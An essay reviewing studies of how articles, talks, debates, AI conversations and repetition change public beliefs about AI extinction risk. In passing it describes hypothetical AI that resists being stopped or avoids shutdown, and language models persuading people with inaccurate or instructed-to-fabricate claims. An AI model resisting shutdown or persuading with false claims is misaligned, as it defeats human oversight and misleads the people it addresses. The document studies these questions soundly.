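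Asking about awareness minutes after people read or watched a warning about AI is close to a memory test, so it is surprising how many did not name AI. Only about 7% had named it beforehand, and awareness did not rise for 60%, so at least 53% must have left AI off their lists both before and after the warning. They may have understood the warning and still thought three other events more likely.

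In April, the Existential Risk Observatory added a question about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives approximate results for each item. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote one of the two Time articles, is among the best-known writers on extinction from AI.

| Item, April 2023 | Share whose awareness rose | Rise in average probability, in points | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
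| The Economist | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | Between 30% and 48% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | 30% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 30% | 4 | 0.9 |

These before-and-after differences may partly reflect participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and the awareness figures count people whose awareness rose without subtracting those whose awareness fell. The averages also don't describe a typical participant. CNN's nine-point average rise came with one of the smallest changes in the median, so a few people probably raised their estimates a lot.

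The Observatory's second report combined the December results with those from a second round and found that longer articles tended to raise awareness in more people. The relationship was weaker for videos.

Length may not have caused this difference, because editors may give more room to a famous author or a better argument. A Washington Post article was about as long as one from Salon but raised awareness much less, so something other than length matters. Among the videos, a CNN clip from December did much better than CNN's item in April. Some commenters on the first report credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and others credited the smooth delivery of another speaker, James Barrat, but one clip isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

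The two rounds also had different audiences. The December participants included Dutch people, and by April at least 80% of each group had heard of ChatGPT. If the April articles were longer on average, some of the apparent effect of length in the combined data could come from the difference in audience.

The surveys also had no control group. Demand effects may grow with length, because after twenty minutes of warnings participants can easily tell which answers the researchers want. If impatient people abandon long articles, the readers who finish them will be unusually interested.

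Chance also affects results in groups of 50. If all ten December items had been equally effective, the best and worst results would still have differed by about 21 percentage points on average. The actual gap was 38 points, so the items probably did differ, but their ranking is partly due to chance. In April the gap was 22 points, and chance alone would typically have produced 19. The seventeen items are also split into articles and videos, so each graph has an average of only eight or nine points. With nine points, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and one unusual article can change it a lot.

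The Observatory suggests that trust in the source explains some of the differences. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time had some trust in that outlet. The figures were 55% for the Fox News article and 62% for the Fox News video, and these two items raised awareness least. If the seven items were ranked at random, these two would take the bottom two places one time in 21, so the result deserves some attention.

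However, trust in an outlet depends on the audience. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, and a commenter on the first report warned that Prolific participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Regular Fox News viewers might rank the outlets in the opposite order. Trust in the outlet also can't explain why one Time article raised estimates by eleven points and the other by four, although much of that gap may be noise because each article had 50 readers.

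### One sentence or several paragraphs

Random assignment removes most of these problems. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and behaviour, ran on 403 Americans in October 2025. Everyone rated their concern about sixteen possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). For each problem, 200 people read a one-sentence definition and 203 read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples.

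The short definition of superintelligence has 28 words, and the longer version adds more than 300. The added text describes a billion AI systems cleverer than any human that coordinate perfectly, and an AI told to make money that resists anyone who tries to stop it. The longer version ends with the possible death of all life on Earth.

On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who read the long descriptions than among those who read the short ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference to people's concern is too strong. A quarter of participants had average scores of 2 or less and the median was 2.63, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.18 points, so the true effect could be anything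 from slightly below zero to about 0.3 points.

An effect of 0.3 would matter. It would be about as large as the effect of five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, though those results concerned AI's capabilities. The best estimate here is 0.14, about half that. Clearer Thinking would have needed roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14.

Not all of the long descriptions were more alarming than the short ones. The long description of biased AI mentions that humans are often biased too, and that their biases may be harder to fix. The one on AI suffering starts by saying that, as far as we know, AI systems are not conscious. Such sentences may be fair, but they could lower concern and hide the effect of more frightening passages elsewhere. Participants had sixteen descriptions to read, so they may also have skimmed.

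Settled opinions better explain why participants did not become much more worried, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. Travis M. suggests that they may already have been too worried to become much more so, but a median of 2.63 is well below 4, and superintelligence, which had one of the longest descriptions, ranked only thirteenth of the sixteen concerns.

### Asking people whether they changed

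A few minutes seem to be enough, judging by a much smaller study. In Wilson's pilot, 79% of participants reported greater concern, and participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including the reading, the two questions and, for most of them, the payment details.

To answer accurately, participants had to remember how concerned they had been before reading and compare that with how they felt afterward. Many people probably don't do this. Someone who was already very worried may choose "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very worried". Someone else may reason that a worrying text must have made them more worried. Twenty of the participants were also Wilson's friends and family, who had a reason to be encouraging.

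The pilot doesn't show much about length either. People spent 1 minute 37 seconds on the text about expert opinion and 4 minutes 11 seconds on a story about humans gradually losing control of AI. On Wilson's scale, from −1 for less concerned to 3 for much more concerned, the story had the highest average, 1.88, but the text about expert opinion came second with 1.52, ahead of two texts that took about twice as long to read. The differences were not statistically significant. Even if they had been, the story might have scored higher because it was a story, not because it was longer.

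### More facts and a live exchange

The largest experiments on how much material it takes to persuade someone are about political issues, not AI risk. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Most participants talked with a model, while some read a single 200-word message written by one. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

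The conversation changed opinions by 2.9 points more than the message when the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by 3.6 points more when it was GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report these differences as increases of 41% and 52%, which implies that the message alone changed opinions by about seven points. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read a 200-word message in about one minute. Roughly, then, one minute of reading changed opinions by seven points and nine minutes of conversation changed them by about ten.

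Unlike a longer text, a conversation lets people raise their own objections and get answers. Argyle et al. (2025) found that interacting with an AI was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. But Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, and a smaller experiment can easily miss a difference of three points.

Facts seem to explain part of what makes a conversation persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or providing facts and evidence. Models told to focus on facts changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. An instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone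 and choice of arguments, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of a claim.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to varying length alone. It mainly compared AI models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, but in one condition the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. The AI's messages then averaged 55 words instead of 294 and arrived after a minute and a half instead of almost at once.

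Conversations with both AIs had between six and seven exchanges, so the restricted AI delivered about 350 words and the unrestricted one about 1,900. The restricted AI changed opinions by about ten points out of 100, and the unrestricted one by about fourteen. The unrestricted AI therefore used more than five times as many words but changed opinions by less than 50% more. Length may not explain all of that difference, because the restricted AI was also slower.

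The number of factual claims per conversation rose from about 12 to about 37. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two measures directly and found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. But the 25 additional claims added only about four points to the ten-point effect of the shorter conversations, so on average each must have added less than each of the first 12.

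A message that makes more claims can also make more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it concentrated on facts, compared with 78% otherwise. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people.

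In the 2026 study, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). An advocate who adds twenty facts about AI to an article and gets five wrong may see no drop in its effect, so they need to check the facts before publication. The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since some models in the 2026 study made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did.

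These results may not fully carry over to AI risk. The paid participants discussed ordinary policy questions, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that conversations this long (a median of 14 minutes) are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

### More words or more arguments

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why texts with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include a claim that suits the listener, or a long list may make the case look strong. If the last reason is right, a longer text could be more persuasive even when it contains nothing new.

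Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) tested a similar question on 120 American psychology students in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They gave the students an interview in which a biologist argued against preserving the environment. Every version had three arguments. Each argument was about 160 words in the long versions and about half that in the short ones, with essentially the same information. One to two weeks earlier, the students had listed whatever facts and personal experiences they could recall on the subject.

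On a fifteen-point scale, the long versions changed opinions by about 1.5 points more than the short ones among students who had listed fewer than four items. The difference was about 0.1 points among those who had listed more than six. These better-informed students responded to the quality of the arguments instead. Wood and colleagues suggest that people who can't easily judge an argument treat length as a sign of strength.

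This study was small, with 8 to 14 students per version at each level of knowledge. The long text had a statistically significant effect only on the least informed group, but the difference between the groups was not itself significant.

Adding new arguments may have a different effect from adding words. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) compared messages with two and six arguments. Six arguments changed opinions more than two among readers who expected to discuss the topic later, and so had a reason to pay attention to the arguments.

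If the pattern in the students' answers holds for AI risk, a longer introduction should help most with people who know little about the subject. The 2026 conversations partly fit this. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, and this lead seems to come largely from the amount of information the AI supplied. The pattern would also help explain the small difference in Clearer Thinking's experiment, where most participants thought they knew a fair amount about AI.

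### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read versions of the same text about AI risk that differed in length. Hou and colleagues gave people warnings from three articles but didn't test a shorter set, so their result can't show whether one article would have had as much effect.

The experiment would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could start with an essay of 6,000 words and have its author cut it to 1,500, 400 and 100 words, with no outlet's name on any version. Control groups would read texts of the same lengths on another subject. The longest version would take about 25 minutes to read, less than half as long as the talk that Kestin and Soares studied at Harvard.

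Comparing two longer texts of equal length would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of arguments. One would explain the few arguments in the 400-word text in more detail, and the other would add new ones. If both changed beliefs equally, an author with 1,500 words could explain the best arguments in more detail instead of adding others.

An experiment would need about 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.1 between two lengths. Testing four lengths would take about 6,400 people, plus the control groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 for their experiments with headlines, so a sample this large is feasible, though long texts cost more because participants expect to be paid for their time.

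The researcher should ask everyone the final questions, including people who stop reading halfway. Otherwise, the long version could seem more persuasive than it is because its least patient readers dropped out. Another group could receive the full essay and be told that they can stop at any time without losing pay. Their answers would show how much the essay changes beliefs when people read only as much as they want.

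## Do talks, debates and long discussions move people who already know the arguments?

An hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 raised estimates of AI risk mostly among people who had not heard much about it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

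About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched the before and after survey answers of 89 of them. Among those 89, the average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
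| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The one remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject. The average change is nearly the same in the first two rows and drops sharply only among people who had heard a great deal. The bottom row covers ten self-described experts, of whom two moved down and none moved up. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people in the row above, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none would. So the experts may not have reacted differently from other well-read attendees.

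The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which looks like a much larger change than six points. But attendees chose among bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares represented each band by its midpoint, so the median could not fall between 50% and 70%. A change from 59% to 61% in the middle person's estimate would have produced the same result.

Both people who wrote the study were on stage, and one of them was the advocate whose talk they were evaluating. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and it began with an average estimate of about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5%, although they were not asked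 to assume that AI companies would go ahead unimpeded.

### Why a familiar argument should have less effect

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how far an argument should move someone. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. That is odds of 1 to 9. The person then meets a new argument with a likelihood ratio of 3, which means that an argument this good would be three times as likely to turn up if the catastrophe were coming as if it were not. The rule is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

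(1/9) × 3 = 3/9

Odds of 3 to 9 are a probability of 3/12, or 25%. Someone who has already counted the argument should not change their estimate, because counting it again would be like treating two copies of one newspaper as independent reports.

(Kestin and Soares also give likelihood ratios, including one of 3,734 to 1. Those compare statistical hypotheses about the survey answers, and they don't measure how strong Soares's arguments were. A person who moves from 50.5% to 56.9% has responded to the whole evening as if it had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.)

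Most people in an audience have heard some of the arguments and not others. If a talk makes five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, together they multiply the odds by about 3. A newcomer who starts at 10% should leave at 25%. A listener who began with the same outlook but has already taken four of the arguments into account should arrive at 21% and also leave at 25%, a change of four points rather than fifteen.

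The Harvard results also don't match two further predictions from this calculation: that people familiar with the arguments would arrive with higher estimates than newcomers, and that the newcomers would then catch up. Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between familiarity and estimates before the event. Afterwards, people with less familiarity tended to give higher estimates than people with more.

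Self-selection could explain why newcomers started with estimates equal to those of familiar attendees, since a newcomer who attends a talk about AI killing everyone is probably already worried for some other reason. It is harder to explain why newcomers ended with higher estimates. Perhaps familiar attendees had also taken the replies to Soares's arguments into account, while newcomers heard the case for danger at length and the case against it only through a moderator's questions. If so, some newcomers should lower their estimates again when they come across the replies.

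### Little room to rise, or a wish to agree

People who already know the arguments might also change their beliefs less because they have less room to change them. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 shifts a person's probability by very different numbers of percentage points, depending on where they start.

| Estimate before the argument | Estimate after it | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
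| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

A person who starts at 90% and fully accepts the argument rises by only six points. This ceiling effect doesn't seem to explain the Harvard results, because the attendees who already knew the arguments apparently hadn't started near the top. Starting estimates also didn't significantly predict whose estimates changed, although a modest relationship could go undetected in a sample of 89.

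Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority had less room to increase, because 93% of attendees already agreed before the event. Afterward, 96% did. The share who agreed strongly started lower and rose more, from 73% to 85%.

Demand effects fit the Harvard results better than ceiling effects do. Newcomers without a settled estimate may find it easier than people who have defended a number for years to give the answer the speaker would like. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 across the whole audience. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident too, and take this as evidence that beliefs really changed. But attendees who want to please the speaker can report both a higher estimate and more confidence in it.

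The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had listened for an hour without changing their minds may have concluded that they already knew the arguments, while people who were startled may have decided that they had known very little. Either reaction would make familiarity seem to reduce the event's effect even if it made no difference. Asking the question in the first survey would have avoided this problem.

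### AI researchers who had not heard the arguments

People who know a lot about AI may still know little about the arguments for AI risk. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. If people respond because the arguments are new to them, an hour of conversation should affect many of these experts.

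In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Ninety-two of them had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments and discussed the researchers' objections. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off. About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend.

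The researchers disagreed about whether either argument was valid. Some thought ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem, or that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before anyone deployed a system. Others replied that humans don't have perfectly aligned goals either.

Gates contacted 86 of them again five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a remarkable result for one conversation, but the question did not cover which way their beliefs had changed. A researcher who came away with better reasons to dismiss the risk could also truthfully report a lasting effect. Gates had also conducted the interviews, so the researchers may have felt it was slightly rude to report no effect, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had not been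 interviewed.

The interview transcripts give some evidence that doesn't depend on memory or politeness. Thirty researchers said at some point that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any job a person can, would never exist. Nine of them also estimated when it might arrive. Gates checked four of the nine, and all four had ruled AGI out first and given an estimate later in the conversation. However, estimating when AGI might arrive is very different from expecting a catastrophe.

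The interviews offer only weak support for the idea that discussions have less effect on people who already know the arguments. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates writes that newcomers may have been more likely to report lasting effects, but that it is hard to tell. The correlation between having heard of AI safety and reporting a change of mind during the interview was −0.06, which is close to zero. Gates also tended not to ask about a change of mind when a researcher seemed frustrated, so the answers come mostly from friendlier conversations.

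This is a rather poor test, because a researcher may have heard the phrase "AI safety" but not the arguments. Researchers who had heard of the field were slightly more likely to accept the arguments, as the calculation with five arguments would predict. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find such arguments plausible are more likely to read about them.

### A debate with two sides

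Gates and Soares both argued for concern. On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian public series, presented both sides equally. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing against it, which would leave about 64% in favour. (Global Nerdy, a personal blog, reports four points.) LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won because the winner is the side that gains votes.

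Munk Debates (2023) also summarised a news report on the debate as showing that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. But the swing is a net figure, so many more people may have changed sides in both directions.

A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show when people change their estimates without changing sides. A listener might lower their estimate of the chance of extinction from 90% to 60% and vote for the motion both times. Another might think the chance is 5% throughout and be unsure whether that counts as "an existential threat". The side that gains votes wins, so supporters of one team have a reason to vote for the other team at the beginning.

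Still, we would expect a small net change if both sides argued about equally well. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 followed by a reply with a ratio of 1/3 leaves a listener's estimate unchanged. In AI Impacts' small poll, printing counterarguments below the arguments was enough to make more people lower their estimates than raise them. A listener can learn a lot from a debate and still leave with the same estimate, so the small net change doesn't show that long events have no effect. But an organiser who gives opponents equal time can't expect the same rise as at Harvard.

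A deliberative poll would better show how ordinary people respond to both sides. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, give everyone balanced briefing material, and let small groups discuss the issue and question experts from both sides. Participants answer the same questions before and after, and a second random sample that does not take part can serve as a control group. Some people decline the invitation, but the participants should resemble the public much more than the audience at a book talk does. On AI risk, the first questionnaire should also ask which arguments people already know, preferably by naming the arguments instead of asking people to rate their own familiarity. The result would show what the public might believe after a weekend of study, rather than after the few minutes most outreach gets.

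### Four months of discussion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that gave people who disagreed about AI risk far more time to discuss it than any public event could. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They estimated the probability of various catastrophes, explained their estimates to one another, and could earn money for persuasive explanations.

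The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* concluded that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The format may explain some of this. Participants who commented on the announcement said that notes were written hastily and that replies took more than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten the subject. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen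 other questions.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offered a less flattering explanation. The lack of movement would be less puzzling if participants had been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than weighing evidence according to Bayes' rule. They would have had little fear of embarrassment, because nobody will check a forecast for 2100 any time soon. Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

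### Eighty hours with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this project, which had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers found the concerned participants mainly through staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy and through the effective altruism community.

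The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The rest of the discussion took place on a forum. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

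They forecast an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their average fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who only corrected a typing error. Random noise would produce about the same split. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised them.

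The remaining disagreement was larger than it looks in percentage points. The median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and still about 210 times as high at the end. The median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2 over the eighty hours, as much as a single weak argument should have raised them.

A ceiling effect can't explain this, because the sceptics started near the bottom of the scale. Demand effects were probably weaker than at Harvard, since the organisers had asked participants to understand the disagreement better, not to agree. Rosenberg and colleagues also found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply misunderstood each other. When everyone was asked for the three best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. The researchers acknowledge that listing an argument doesn't prove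 a deep understanding of it, but few people who encounter outreach will ever know the arguments even that well.

### Closed minds or old arguments

The sceptics had taken part in the tournament before they joined the smaller project, so their estimates probably already reflected many of the arguments. That would explain why those estimates hardly moved, but not why two people who know the same arguments give estimates of 25% and 0.1%. Such people must have begun from different assumptions or given the arguments different weight.

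Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, others have often gone extinct. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Small differences in trust compound quickly over several arguments. If one person gives five independent arguments a likelihood ratio of 3 each and another gives each a ratio of 1, their odds will differ by a factor of 243, even if they began with the same estimate.

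Part of the gap was also about timing and what counts as a catastrophe. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore already thought AI was dangerous in the long run, and more arguments to that effect would not have addressed their main disagreement.

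One way to tell whether people are entrenched or have already weighed the arguments is to see whether new evidence changes their minds. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures had begun to speak out about the risk. These participants were still open to new evidence. They had heard the sceptics' arguments for weeks, but changed their estimates mostly because of the news.

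A campaign that gets governments to take AI risk seriously may lower well-informed people's estimates of the risk, because they now expect someone to act. A survey could therefore make a successful campaign look like a failure. Kestin and Soares avoided this by telling attendees to assume that AI companies would face little interference.

The sceptics are harder to persuade. They told the researchers that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 points to about 21.5,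 averaged over both possible answers.

Arithmetic explains some of this apparent stubbornness, and sceptics who expect to remain sceptics may just be consistent. A consistent person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

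Social ties probably played a part too. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. Giving weight to this can be sensible, because when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, they may all hear good arguments without changing their minds.

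Research on other subjects suggests that entrenched beliefs can still change. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with an AI that answered each person's own reasons substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. If facts can change such beliefs, trained forecasters seem unlikely to be immune to facts. But facts can't yet settle what AI will do by 2100 the way they can show that a past event didn't happen.

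Scholars who work on similar projects with their opponents also rarely give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

Getting near-term forecasts wrong may not change the sceptics' minds much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that tournament participants underestimated how well language models would soon do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. But in the 2023 project, neither group had treated progress on most abilities as a strong reason to change its estimate of catastrophe, so a superforecaster can admit to having been badly wrong about the test scores and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

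## What does repetition add, and how long do effects last?

Repeating a message seems to make its effect last longer, but there is little evidence that it makes the effect larger. About half of the effect of a single message is often gone within a week or two, and very little may remain after two months. These findings come from research on climate change, health and politics. No published experiment on AI risk messages seems to have repeated them over several days, or to have surveyed both a message group and a control group again weeks later.

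People who study AI risk messages know about this gap. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* acknowledges that the organisation did not investigate how long its effects lasted, and cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. *AI X-risk in the news*, which reports the organisation's second round of surveys, calls for studies that follow people over time. Kestin and Soares collected their second set of answers right after the Harvard event, so their data can't show whether the rise in estimates lasted even until the next day. Vael Gates contacted AI researchers again about six months after interviewing them, and half reported a lasting effect, but there was no comparison group.

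### Why hearing it again might help

People tend to like things more when they have come across them before, even if they don't remember doing so. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect and have found it with words, symbols and faces. A related finding, the illusory truth effect, is that repeated statements seem truer than new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

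*Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* (Secară and Opre, 2026) reviews research on how repetition affects belief. Repetition has increased belief in both true and false claims about tobacco and Covid-19, and it works even when claims are labeled as uncertain or as advertising. The first few repetitions add the most, and repetitions add more when they are spread out over time. The effect seems to fade, since one set of experiments found it was strongest immediately after the repetition.

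The claim that AI could escape human control may seem bizarre the first time someone reads it and ordinary by the tenth. That would help outreach, but repetition would help just as much if the claim were false. Advocates who want the public to be right, and not just worried, have reason to be uneasy about relying on repetition.

The effect may also be of limited use for outreach. Most of these experiments ask people to judge short, isolated statements. Repetition can make a sentence about losing control of AI slightly more believable to someone without changing their estimate of the chance of extinction.

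Repetition also makes a danger come to mind more easily. This should help most with awareness, because a person who has heard about AI risk three times this month is more likely to name it unprompted.

Outside experiments, many people skip the first article or read only half of it, and a second article gives them another chance to take in the message. Participants in experiments are paid to read the first article properly, so experiments largely miss this benefit and may underestimate what repetition does for an ordinary audience.

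### Why it might stop helping

Frightening things become less frightening with familiarity. Therapists use this process, called habituation, to treat phobias, and it could also weaken people's response to warnings about AI. People may also develop message fatigue, which is weariness or irritation from hearing the same message too often. Or they may notice that someone is trying to influence them and resist, which psychologists call reactance.

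People who hear every year that AI could kill everyone may also start to treat the warnings as false alarms because it hasn't happened yet. This is poor reasoning if the warnings were about the 2030s, but it is easy to imagine people making this mistake.

Whether repetition irritates people may depend on their view of scientific authority. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* summarises a 2023 study in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Among people with an unfavourable view of scientific authority, repetition made the messages harder to understand and more exhausting to read, and support for measures against climate change fell. Among people with a favourable view, repetition made the messages easier to read, and support rose.

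If the same is true of AI, a campaign that repeatedly quotes famous scientists could win over people who trust scientists while losing people who don't, so the average might hardly change. However, researchers can't randomly assign people a view of scientific authority, so another difference between the two groups, such as education or interest in the subject, may explain part of this result.

### Three climate messages instead of one

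The best evidence on repetition comes from *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, which surveyed a panel of 2,588 people in five waves. Participants received either one persuasive message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. The researchers tracked their opinions for up to ten weeks after the first message.

Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but the effect lasted longer. After a week, 83% of the effect remained with three messages, compared with 32% with one. After eight weeks this advantage had disappeared, and 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded.

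If all these percentages refer to people whom the messages initially persuaded, the extra messages delayed the fading but didn't leave noticeably more of them persuaded after eight weeks. With one message, 68% changed back in the first week. The fading must then have slowed down, because at that rate only about one in 9,000 would still have been persuaded after eight weeks. With three messages, only 17% changed back in the first week. At that rate, 23% would still have been persuaded after eight weeks, but fewer were, so the fading must have sped up.

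Delaying the fading of opinions can still be worthwhile. If opinions faded in a straight line between the measurements, then on average over the eight weeks, about 25% of the people persuaded by one message would still have been persuaded, compared with 51% for three messages. That difference would matter to an organisation that wants support for a vote next month, but much less to one that wants the public to worry about AI for the next ten years.

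Three messages also take longer to read than one, so the effects may have lasted longer because people read more in total, and one longer message might have worked as well. The researchers found no evidence of a backlash, and the effects did not differ between supporters of different parties. This is somewhat reassuring after the study of 845 people, although the party someone supports is not the same as their attitude to scientific authority.

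### A week or two of daily messages

People don't seem to get used to frightening climate news within a few days. In the first of two experiments reported in *Fanning the flames or burning out* (2023), participants read a different threatening news story about climate change on each of three consecutive days, and their fear did not fade. Their hope showed no consistent pattern, and they considered the issue important throughout.

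The second experiment lasted seven days. Fear and intentions to act rose until around the sixth exposure, then levelled off. The personal importance of the issue and people's confidence that they could do something about it rose steadily all week. All of these effects were small. The levelling off is hard to interpret because there was only one more exposure after the sixth.

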